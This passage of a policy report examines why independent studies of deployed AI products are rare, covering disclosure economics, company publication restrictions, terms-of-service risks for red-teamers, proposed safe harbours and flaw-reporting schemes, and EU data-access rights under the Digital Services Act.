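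Companies still hired about twice as many of these graduates as universities did. The academic figure may also overstate how many stayed in academia permanently, because it doesn't separate professorships from temporary research posts. For computing as a whole, the Computing Research Association (CRA) reports little change in industry's share of new American PhDs with known jobs, from 60.4% in 2020 to 61.4% in 2025.

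Pay is one attraction of building AI systems. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) links the competition for these graduates to skills that improve AI applications and can increase a company's revenue. A student who hopes for such an offer has a good reason to show that she can build systems. AI companies also employ people to test their models, so evaluation experience has some value too, but an employer can control what its staff publish about its products.

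Limited computing power should make studies of existing AI products attractive to academics, but they can also build on a small scale. The United Nations University notes that industry produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025. Few universities can afford to train such models, whereas anyone with a modest budget can send a thousand questions to a chatbot. But a department can still develop a training method on a modest model or add a component to someone else's, and the resulting paper will meet reviewers' usual expectations.

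### What evaluation venues accept

The field does reward some work on testing, as the success of benchmarks shows. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures for testing image-recognition software, is among the most cited projects in AI, and Epstein and colleagues described it as a ubiquitous standard for performance. It gave developers a shared way to show that a new system was better. Companies use benchmarks for the same purpose. OpenAI included a score on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, when it announced GPT-5.5. Such publicity helps a benchmark become a standard that others use and cite. Companies are unlikely to publicize an audit that exposes a product's failures when they launch the next version.

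A good benchmark score can also reveal little about what happens when people use a product. It may show that a chatbot answers medical exam questions correctly, but not how the chatbot responds when a worried relative plays down the symptoms. The test of ChatGPT Health came closer to measuring this kind of behaviour.

Researchers who study deployed AI systems do have places to publish. FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, published Gender Shades at its first meeting in 2018 and the paper by Birhane and colleagues in 2022. ICML accepted the comparison of developers' and outsiders' evaluations by Reuel and colleagues. For 2026, NeurIPS renamed its Datasets and Benchmarks track "Evaluations & Datasets", explaining that evaluation had become a subject of scientific study in its own right and that a submission need not beat an earlier result. In the call for papers,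 the organisers promise reviews about as strict as the main track's and publication in the same proceedings, and they include empirical audits among the work they expect to receive.

The student could probably submit a study of ChatGPT Health to this track. NeurIPS lists *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (Gu and colleagues, 2025), which reports negative results from experiments on medical AI, among the track's model papers. But most of the track's categories concern tools for evaluation. The auditing categories cover earlier evaluations and datasets, and reviewers of an empirical analysis must ask whether it yields insights about data or evaluation practice. To meet that criterion, she might have to argue that standard medical benchmarks overstate how safely chatbots handle emergencies. That would be worth knowing, but a hospital deciding whether to recommend the product mainly needs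 to know how often it fails.

The human-centred evaluation category suits her better. It includes user studies and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. A finding can qualify by improving understanding of safety or of how people interact with AI.

Researchers may not carry out many audits even if a venue accepts them. Silva found that few ethics papers and hardly any safety papers drew evidence from audits, though that count predates the new NeurIPS rules. NeurIPS announced its first decisions under those rules on 24 September 2026. Counting the accepted papers that examine products in use would give an early indication of whether the rules have made a difference.

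## Why do AI companies publish only part of what they learn about their products?

OpenAI could study ChatGPT Health more easily than the Mount Sinai team did, because it has every version of the product and users' conversations with it, and it doesn't need a conference to accept the results. But a company that tests its own product can read the results before deciding whether to publish them, and bad results may reduce sales. This gives companies a reason to publish only the results that flatter them. In the early 1980s economists pointed out that companies might not do this, because customers can draw conclusions from silence.

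### Why silence should not pay

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the reasoning with boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box, and the buyer knows that he knows. The seller may be vague or say nothing, but he may not lie. If he says that a box holds at least six apples, the buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. For the same reason, the buyer should conclude that a box with no label is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number, even if he has no competitors.

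Paul Milgrom made a similar argument in the same year. As *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarizes it, the firm with the best results publishes them, buyers infer that the silent firms have worse results, and so the firm with the second-best results publishes too. Economists call this unravelling. Smith's Stanford lecture, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only those above 3.8 report their grades, people assume that anyone who stays silent has a 2.9, the average of the rest. Everyone above 2.9 then gains by reporting, which lowers the average of the silent students to 2.45, and the process repeats down to the lowest grades.

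If AI products worked like this, a hospital choosing a medical chatbot would assume the worst about any company that published no error rate for emergencies, so every company except the worst would publish one. Yet developers omitted from their release reports about two-thirds of the points that Reuel and colleagues looked for, so some of the argument's conditions must not hold.

Grossman stated several of these conditions explicitly. Buyers must be able to check a claim easily after the sale, as they can by counting apples, and the seller must be able to explain it easily. He mentioned a doctor whose research on ulcers might take four years of medical training to explain to a patient. A developer's claim that its model shows little bias is hard to check without the test questions and the scoring rule, and many buyers couldn't judge those. The argument also requires buyers to know that the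 seller has the information, and it often fails for AI because they don't.

### When buyers can't tell whether a company has tested

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information that would move their company's share price but not its future earnings. Smith presents a model from this work, which Jung and Kwon developed in 1988, where a manager sometimes has no information and can't prove it. When the manager says nothing, buyers can't tell whether the company is hiding something or has nothing to report.

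Suppose 1,200 companies each sell one product, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 1, and buyers pay whatever quality they expect. Three-quarters of the companies hold test results. Suppose also that those with a result below 1/3 keep quiet:

- 300 companies have no results. Their products average 1/2.
- 300 companies hold results below 1/3 and stay silent. Their products average 1/6.
- 600 companies hold results above 1/3 and publish them.

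A buyer can't tell the two silent groups apart, so he expects the average of both, which is 1/3. A company with a result of 0.3 therefore gets more by staying silent, while one with a result of 0.4 gets more by publishing. A third of the companies that hold results hide them, and they continue to do so even though buyers fully understand the situation, because no one would gain by choosing differently.

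The same reasoning works for any probability p that a company holds results. The threshold t, below which companies stay silent, must equal the average quality of all silent companies:

t = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + p × t × t/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t]

The first term in the numerator comes from companies without results. The second comes from those hiding results, which make up a share p × t of all companies and have an average quality of t/2. Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

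t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

With p = 0.75, this is (0.5 − 0.25)/0.75, or 1/3.

| Companies that hold results | Threshold for publishing | Share of all companies that hide results | Share of silent companies that are hiding results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.46 | 12% | 13% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

As more companies test their products, the threshold falls because silence looks more suspicious. But the number of companies hiding results rises until three-quarters of all companies test, and then it falls. The outcome approaches the one in the apple example only when buyers are nearly certain that every company has tested.

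The model fits many questions about AI well. For example, a customer cannot know whether a developer ever measured how its chatbot responds to people who write in dialect. The model fits less well when a company has said that it ran tests. Smith observes that managers clearly have the information in many real settings, and he thinks the cost of disclosure is the more likely explanation for withholding it in those cases.

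Robert Verrecchia and others added that cost to the theory in the early 1980s. It might be the expense of verifying a result, or the harm done when a competitor learns from it. If publishing costs c and quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1, a company publishes only when its quality exceeds 2c. At a cost of 0.1, companies with quality below 0.2 publish nothing, even though buyers know they all have results, and at a cost of 0.5 no company publishes.

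In both models, buyers estimate the quality of silent companies' products correctly on average, so silence doesn't mislead them as a group. But a hospital that buys one product can still end up committed to one that is worse than it estimated.

### A duty to publish can discourage testing

One remedy is a law that makes companies publish whatever results they hold, but such a law could also reduce testing. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) found that a seller who would otherwise test a product may decline to do so when disclosure is mandatory.

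The example above shows how this can happen, if we assume that companies don't know their product's quality until they test it. Without the law, a company that has no results receives 1/3, because buyers suspect it of hiding something. A company that tests can publish any result above 1/3 and otherwise stay silent, which earns it 5/9 on average. Testing is therefore worth 2/9, or about 0.22, before subtracting the cost of the test. If the law is in force and everyone obeys it, buyers know that a silent company hasn't tested, so they pay 1/2, the average quality of an untested product. A company that tests also earns 1/2 on average, since its good and bad results average out. It therefore gains nothing from testing, and loses money if the test costs anything.

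*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) applies similar reasoning to dangerous products and concludes that society could sometimes be better off leaving disclosure voluntary. For any given amount of knowledge, mandatory disclosure is better because consumers can use the information, but companies learn more about risks when they are allowed to keep bad news to themselves.

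Real companies also test to find faults they need to fix, and a developer selling a coding assistant has to know whether the assistant's code runs. A disclosure law is most likely to discourage tests that would neither improve the product nor help sell it, such as a study of whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier. Matthews and Postlewaite discussed laws that also require testing, which would close this loophole, but someone would have to decide which tests to require.

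Heavier penalties for concealment may not work as intended either. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who owes damages if he hid an estimate of an asset's value from the buyer. The seller discloses less often as the damages or the chance of being caught rise, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more to a silent seller. This reasoning applies better to a firm buying software under contract than to a patient whom a chatbot has told to wait, since the patient may never learn that the company had test results.

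### What developers told interviewers

In September 2025 Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit organisations that develop AI models to learn why developers do or don't evaluate their models' social impacts and report what they find. The interviews lasted 45 to 90 minutes each, and the published account gives no names.

One person at a for-profit developer said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said bias received reasonable attention but wasn't a priority, and that the political climate made it "something we downplay". Another called the environment a "touchy subject" and said companies reported nothing because they didn't want to look bad.

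The remark about the environment is hard to reconcile with the idea that buyers don't know whether a company has results, because everyone knows that a company with its own data centres pays for electricity. One interviewee complained that some providers won't reveal where their data centres are, so a developer that rents computing power may have less to report. But the sharp fall in environmental reporting after 2022 is easier to explain by customers' lack of interest. Few people choose a chatbot by its emissions, so a company loses hardly any sales by staying silent, whereas publishing a large number could bring bad headlines.

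Bias raises a different problem because some customers and politicians want a company to work on it, while others regard such work as political. CLS Blue Sky Blog presents silence as the safest course when a firm is unsure what its audience wants, and the comment about the political climate fits that description.

Developers report more about the risks that worry their customers. One interviewee said that businesses focus on toxic output because it threatens their reputations, whereas bias and unequal performance seem less likely to embarrass them. Sensitive content was the topic that developers covered most consistently. This roughly fits Grossman's argument, since these buyers might hold silence against a supplier. Another interviewee gave a simpler explanation, that offensive content is easier to measure.

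Some of the gaps in the reports probably reflect ignorance rather than concealment. Interviewees mentioned a shortage of research staff and a lack of meaningful tests for most kinds of social impact, and one described designing new tests as "incredibly time consuming". Ten interviews can't show how much each reason contributes to the gaps. Most of the participants came from Europe and North America, and some of their comments were about other companies' behaviour rather than their own.

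### Publication rules at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says that the newspaper's account came from seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Investing.com's *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) says that certain papers now faced a six-month embargo and that researchers needed several approvals. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers entirely. All three articles repeat the Financial Times story, so they are not independent evidence for it.

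The scientists said the rules were meant to protect the company's lead over its competitors, which Google has reason to worry about. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind most current chatbots, and published it for anyone to use. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* repeats the newspaper's quote from a current DeepMind researcher, who could not imagine the company doing so now. Public criticism focused on this loss of published methods. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, doubted that Google would still release a project like AlphaFold, its program for predicting the structure of proteins, as readily.

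Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind had also held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models. For the study of deployed AI systems, this matters more than withholding new techniques. Competitors can copy a technique such as the transformer but would gain little from learning that Gemini did badly on a test, so the obvious reason to withhold such a result is to protect the product's reputation.

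The researchers also said that DeepMind held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. This is more surprising, because one would expect a company to publicize its rival's faults. Perhaps managers feared that OpenAI would respond by publishing weaknesses in DeepMind's models. If companies do hold back for that reason, competition will expose fewer weaknesses than one might hope.

### The dispute over economic research at OpenAI

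A similar dispute at OpenAI concerned research on how AI affects jobs. Wired reported in December 2025 that the economist Tom Cunningham had left the company in September after growing frustrated with limits on what he could publish (eWeek, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, 2025). In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. At least one other member of the economic research team had also left. Anonymous sources said the company had become more cautious about work on job losses and preferred positive findings, such as a report that its products saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

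OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesman, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024, and that this work covered disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in an internal message that OpenAI shouldn't avoid hard subjects. But he wrote that people expected OpenAI to take responsibility for the outcomes because it was also the leading company putting AI into the world. That responsibility is a good reason to act on bad findings, but it isn't obviously a reason to publish fewer of them.

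Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who left in October 2024, had made a similar complaint. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* quotes a post in which he said the company was so prominent, and so many people reviewed its publications from different angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. His account suggests that a company can narrow what its staff publish without anyone deciding to hide a result, if each reviewer removes whatever worries them. Gizmodo also reports that Chatterji answers to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, so the executive responsible for OpenAI's public standing also oversees its economists.

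OpenAI has since published on the disputed subject. In an April 2026 study, its labour economist Alex Martin Richmond judged reorganisation or expansion more likely than outright losses in one group of jobs, according to Morningstar's *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated*. The study counts against the idea that the company avoids the topic, and its conclusion may well be right. But readers don't know what else the team has found, so they can't tell whether this reassuring study is typical of the team's work or just the part that passed review, and OpenAI has no easy way to show them.

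### What companies do publish

Companies nevertheless publish a good deal about their own products. When they release a model, they often issue a system card, also called a model card. Reuel and colleagues note that customers commonly rely on the results in these cards instead of running their own tests, partly because reading them requires no computing power. A card can therefore help sell the product. The table shows the average level of detail in five companies' reporting on social impacts, on the same 0-to-3 scale as before.

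| Company | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental cost | Privacy | All seven kinds of impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 0.50 | 1.18 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Mistral | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 |

All five gave more detail about sensitive content than about privacy. Meta's environmental score shows that a large company can report its environmental impact in detail when it chooses to. The scores leave out subjects such as biological weapons, as well as joint reports with outside evaluators, so Anthropic's low average doesn't mean that it publishes little about safety in general.

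A company may also publish a model's card late. At an international summit in 2024, Google and other companies promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and announced that it beat competitors on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins", but published no card. Google published a simplified six-page card three weeks after the model first became available, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

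Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reports that a Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company had tested the model before release and would publish a report. If so, customers knew that results existed, and Dye's explanation for silence doesn't apply. Google immediately published the scores that favoured its product, but published the safety information only after many customers had started using the model. OpenAI had also published the card for its Deep Research product weeks late.

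A company that studies how people use its product can tell the public things that nobody else can find out. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to examine conversations with its chatbot Claude while protecting users' privacy. Strauss and colleagues point out that Clio covers only people who use Anthropic's own app, not the businesses that reach Claude through the API, so a bank's customer-service program built on Claude would not appear in the results.

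OpenAI presented its own usage data at a public event in April 2026, with two of its economists and two outside academics on the panel. The host asked where AI was creating value, and why some effects were easy to feel personally but hard to see in economic statistics. These questions were reasonable but mostly concerned benefits. OpenAI holds the data and decides which questions to study with it, so by the test used here, such a study isn't independent even if all its numbers are correct.

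Companies sometimes publish bad news too. Anthropic has reported that people used Claude to write malicious software, run recruitment fraud and manage networks of fake accounts for political campaigns. Smith lists several reasons why managers disclose bad news: it can build a reputation for honesty, reduce the risk of a lawsuit over late disclosure, or help sales in the long run. A report on misuse may build a reputation for honesty with little embarrassment to the company, because it describes wrongdoing by users whom the company caught. Strauss and colleagues observe that AI companies' disclosures centre almost entirely on malicious use and neglect harm from ordinary commercial use, such as features that keep people talking for too long.

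Warnings can also serve a company's interests, or at least appear to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said repeatedly that AI could automate much office work, and the White House adviser David Sacks accused the company of spreading fear to shape regulation. Whether or not Sacks was right, a company that publishes alarming statements may still withhold some of its findings.

### The case for withholding

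Privacy is the most persuasive reason for withholding some information. People tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell only a doctor or a lawyer, and removing names from a conversation doesn't always hide who wrote it. A company can release totals instead of transcripts, though Strauss and colleagues complain that the chat data available to outsiders are either old or too heavily aggregated to be very useful. Privacy is a reason to protect users' conversations, but it has little bearing on tests that use fictional patients.

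Security justifies some delay in publishing. If a company publishes the exact wording that gets past its chatbot's safeguards, other people will copy it before the company can fix the fault. The company could still report how often such attacks succeed and give the details later.

A known weakness can also have severe consequences for one company alone. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic turned both off for everyone. Sherwood News reports that officials had given the company verbal evidence of a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic played down the attack and said that it might also work on other companies' models, including GPT-5.5. If it did, only Anthropic faced these consequences for a weakness that several companies shared. This episode gives managers a reason to hesitate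 before being the first to publish a similar finding.

Trade secrets are harder to assess because the term can cover almost anything. Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as anything whose disclosure reduces the present value of a company's cash flows. By that definition, a high error rate is proprietary because disclosing it drives customers away. Most people would accept secrecy for a training method, which a competitor could copy, but not for a defect that merely makes the product less attractive.

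Smith explains that a company has a reason to hide good news about demand for a type of product because it attracts competitors, whereas news of the company's own technical progress may discourage them. Rivals could learn where to sell from a study showing which professions pay most for a chatbot. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have a commercial reason to leave such details out of their usage studies. They have no such reason to hide how often a chatbot invents legal citations.

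Companies also face a real risk of lawsuits, which gives them a motive to avoid learning about harm as well as to withhold what they learn. If a company measures a danger and keeps selling the product, an injured user's lawyer can use the measurement to show that the company knew about the danger. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that releasing usage records could expose companies to liability, and think that outside access on a useful scale will probably require some legal protection. Reuel and colleagues also suggest protecting companies that report in good faith.

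Such protection would have to be narrow. If publishing a result freed a company from responsibility for the harm described in it, the company would have less reason to fix the product. A law could instead prevent courts from treating the act of testing as evidence of negligence, while leaving the company liable for what its product does. Without such protection, a company's lawyers would still have a reason to advise against publishing how often its medical chatbot missed emergencies in fictional test cases, even though the figure would not reveal patient information, a method of attack or the product's design.

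## What stops outside researchers from doing the studies themselves?

Outside researchers can test many AI products without asking the company for anything. For example, they can open an account, describe fictional patients to a chatbot and publish its answers. But opening the account requires accepting a contract that may forbid the test, which makes some research risky. The account also shows researchers only their own conversations, so they can't answer some questions however carefully they work.

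### Terms of service and suspended accounts

An AI company's terms of service let it close the account of anyone who breaks its usage policy, or sue them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined these rules at seven developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The rules commonly banned attempts to get around a model's safeguards or to make it produce hate speech, misinformation or abusive images. They didn't make clear when a researcher could do these things to test the safeguards.

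Such rules matter most for research into the most dangerous behaviour. A researcher can ask a chatbot about an asthma attack without breaking them, but one who tests whether it will help a user plan self-harm may violate its terms with every message. Longpre and colleagues, who had talked to other testers, warned that researchers may choose milder tests to stay out of trouble, such as testing text rather than images.

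Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. It repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, after he found what he called a "visual plagiarism problem" in its product. Researchers can soon lose hundreds of dollars in unrefunded subscriptions, and a blocked credit card or email address makes it harder to open a new account. A suspension may also disrupt a university laboratory's other projects, which often depend on the same access. In early 2024 Longpre and colleagues could find an appeals process at only three of the seven companies they checked.

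It is hard to say how often this happens. Longpre and colleagues withheld the details of most suspensions to protect the researchers, so nobody else can check them, and they didn't talk to anyone the rules had already deterred. They also wrote that OpenAI often enforced its policy loosely. Gringras and Salahshoor found thousands of papers, which shows that the terms don't prevent ordinary testing. The terms are most likely to deter people who want to study serious misuse and whose work depends on keeping an account.

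Some companies run access programmes that give researchers permission to test, sometimes with free credits, but the company chooses who gets in, and applicants may never hear back. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that researchers may worry about hurting their chances of a job at the company they test. Companies hire most new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada, so doctoral students have some reason to worry even if no company has ever rejected an applicant for testing its systems.

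### Computer-misuse and copyright law

Besides closing an account, a company in the United States can use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to sue someone who accesses its computers without authorisation or beyond what it authorised. It is unclear how the Act applies to a person who merely types an unusual request into a chatbot. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case and alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. The Times made its requests to prepare a lawsuit, but researchers use similar ones to test whether a model repeats its training data.

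Researchers have also sought protection from copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works, but the US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. In the latest round, researchers requested an exemption for studies of AI "trustworthiness", including bias. NTIA, the federal telecommunications agency that the office must consult, supported the request. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that the office refused it in October 2024. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that Shira Perlmutter, who headed the office, said the problems came from companies' control of their online platforms rather than from section 1201.

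This refusal did limited damage because the Copyright Office explained that common AI research techniques don't violate section 1201 (Alger, 2024, *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*). The Hacking Policy Council, a group that promotes legal protection for security testing, had asked for this clarification several times, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law welcomed it in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. Someone who only sends messages to a chatbot now has less to fear from copyright law, but a company can still close her account, which no copyright exemption could have prevented.

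### Prices and products that change

Usage fees are usually a smaller problem. The ChatGPT Health test needed 960 exchanges, and running each one twenty times to measure how much the answers vary would take 19,200. A funded university team can probably afford that many short text questions. Fees matter more for researchers without grants and for studies of long conversations.

More funding can't stop a product from changing while outsiders study it. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* gives an example from Google Search, which shows AI-written summaries called AI Overviews above the links. In September 2025 AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit that studies automated systems, searched for information about the German government. Several summaries described Olaf Scholz as chancellor, although he had left office. When AlgorithmWatch tried again later, summaries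 appeared less often on political topics. It had just joined a complaint to the German regulator, but outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had responded to the complaint or changed the product for some other reason.

Even when a product stays the same, outside researchers may not know which part of it they have tested. If a chatbot refuses a request, the model may have declined, or a separate filter may have blocked the message before it reached the model. Longpre and colleagues note that rigorous work often needs lasting access to a fixed version of a model and to its internal calculations, which companies rarely provide for their commercial systems.

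### What only usage records can show

An outside researcher can send a product test inputs to measure how often it fails on each kind of case, but she can't learn how often real users bring it each kind. Suppose a medical chatbot gives unsafe advice in 5% of obvious emergencies and 60% of subtle ones. If 90% of the emergencies that users describe are obvious, it fails in 10.5% of them (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60%). If only 30% are obvious, it fails in 43.5%. Her tests can measure both error rates correctly and still not show which overall failure rate is right. The company has the records needed to work that out.

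AlgorithmWatch faced the same difficulty with AI Overviews. It could find false summaries by searching, but to learn whether the summaries were taking readers away from news sites, it needed to know how many people still click on a link after a search and how many stop at the summary. A newspaper can count its own visitors, but only Google can compare what all its users did.

Usage records have gaps too. They may show that a chatbot told someone with chest pain to wait, but not whether she went to hospital anyway. They also make it harder to find causes, because people who play down their symptoms may differ in many other ways from people who don't. The Mount Sinai team, by contrast, could change one sentence in a case and keep everything else the same. A good study of a medical chatbot would use the records to find out what people ask, then test the chatbot on cases in the same proportions.

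### How security researchers won protection

Security researchers once faced similar threats. Companies sued or threatened academics who found security holes in software, and over time the field developed several protections.

One custom is that a researcher who finds a weakness reports it to the company privately, gives the company time to fix it, and then publishes. A vulnerability disclosure policy sets the rules, including how long the researcher must wait and how to treat any personal data she comes across. Gender Shades did something similar when it sent the companies it audited its results before publication.

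Many companies also pay for reports through bug bounty programmes. HackerOne, which runs these programmes for other companies, recommends that they include a safe harbour, a promise not to punish research done in good faith and within stated rules. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor FAQ* explains that because the law leaves much unclear, a company should state outright that it considers such research authorised. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act concerns access without authorisation, so this statement removes most of the grounds for a lawsuit before testing starts.

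In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To qualify, researchers must aim solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, try to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make things safer. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

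Most of this doesn't clearly cover AI behaviour. The Justice Department's definition concerns security flaws, and a chatbot telling an asthma patient to wait isn't one in the usual sense. Companies also have less reason to cooperate. A company will normally agree that a flaw that lets thieves steal data is a fault, and it can fix the flaw before the details are published. But it may not agree that its chatbot flatters people too much, and there may be no quick fix.

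### The proposals for AI

Longpre and colleagues proposed in March 2024 that AI companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone who tested its product in good faith and followed its disclosure policy. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend that person's account for the same work. More than 350 people signed an open letter that month supporting the idea.

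They wanted the protection to cover every kind of output that a usage policy forbids, and they insisted that the company must not be the only judge of a researcher's good faith. Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbours for security research, but both reserved "final and sole discretion" to judge good faith. Those terms give little protection to a researcher whose results embarrass the company, since it can decide after reading them that she didn't act in good faith.

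One objection is that criminals will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection depends on what a person did, which others can judge afterwards, and that anything illegal stays illegal. This works well for lawsuits, which come later anyway, but less well for suspensions, because a company has to decide quickly whether to stop someone who is asking its model for help with a weapon. They therefore suggest that universities or non-profit groups vouch for researchers in advance, or that companies review suspensions on appeal. Vouching would be faster, but it would help people at well-known institutions most and might leave out an independent artist like Southen.

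A second paper, *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, followed in 2025. Its 34 authors included people from Microsoft, Google, Hugging Face and HackerOne. Longpre and Appel point out in their summary, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, that a weakness in one company's model often exists in others too. Someone who finds it may tell only one developer, leaving the others unaware.

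The paper offers a standard form for reporting flaws. A report names the system and gives the time of the test, so the company knows which version to check. It also describes the flaw, explains how to reproduce it, and states which policy it violates. If the flaw concerns a model's answers, the report should include how often the bad answer appears, because a single shocking reply doesn't show how many users would see it.

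Reports would go to a new Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass them to every affected developer, the makers of apps built on the models, government agencies and, after a delay, the public. The paper also proposes "flaw bounties" that pay for reports of more than security problems. Companies would still learn of a flaw before the public and could ask for more time to fix it. The independence of the findings would depend on who made the final decision on that request. A researcher who accepted a bounty and lost the right to publish would also no longer be independent.

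Companies have adopted only parts of this. After reading a draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, although the wording left its scope somewhat unclear. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection. That June, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), by an expert group convened at the request of California's governor, also backed safe harbours for outside evaluators.

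In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research, based on its 2022 safe harbour for software. According to CyberScoop, it extends to AI safety and to unintended behaviour that can affect security. HackerOne's customers can use it alongside the older one (MSSP Alert, *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems*), but it protects researchers only if the company they test has adopted it. There appears to be no public list of AI developers that have adopted it, and no later survey like Stanford's. As of October 2026, researchers still have to read each company's terms and decide how far to trust them.

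### A legal right to data in Europe

The European Union has instead given researchers a right to data. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It requires these services to open data, through two routes, to researchers who study "systemic risks", such as illegal content or harm to elections, public health, minors or the diversity of the media.

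| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical data | Posts that anyone can see | Click records, reported content, internal rules |
| Who can apply | Researchers without commercial interests, including those at non-profit groups | The same, if they also belong to a research organisation |
| Who decides | The company | The regulator in the EU country where the company is based |
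| In effect since | 2023 | October 2025 |
| Must the researcher publish? | No | Yes, free of charge |

Both routes require researchers to disclose their funding, protect personal data and request only the data their study needs. Researchers don't have to live in the EU, as *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* points out, but the risk they study has to concern the EU.

To get non-public data, a researcher applies through an online portal. She may send the application to the regulator in her own country, which gives an opinion, but the regulator in the company's country decides. For most large platforms, the deciding regulator is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. If the regulator approves, it grants her "vetted researcher" status and sends the company a formal request for the data. It can end her access later if she no longer meets the conditions, according to Mondaq.

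This route fits this report's definition of independence better than any company programme, because the company doesn't choose the researcher and the researcher has promised to publish. So far, though, it has been very hard to use. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how they and a colleague applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. On 19 February 2026 they learned that they had failed five of the seven conditions. They hadn't proved that they worked at universities, because their documents weren't in an official language of the authority that made the decision. The other four conditions they failed concerned independence from commercial interests, data security, the reasons for the data and time periods requested, and how they would publish results without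 exposing personal data.

The applicants were well prepared. Two of the three had taken part in a pilot project on Article 40, and their security plans followed standards that had won them research grants. Goanta and Iamnitchi partly blame themselves because they applied before the regulators had issued much guidance. They now advise treating the application as a legal procedure for the whole university, with its lawyers, data protection officer and security staff involved from the start. Few researchers have easy access to such staff, and a team from two universities also needs a contract between the universities.

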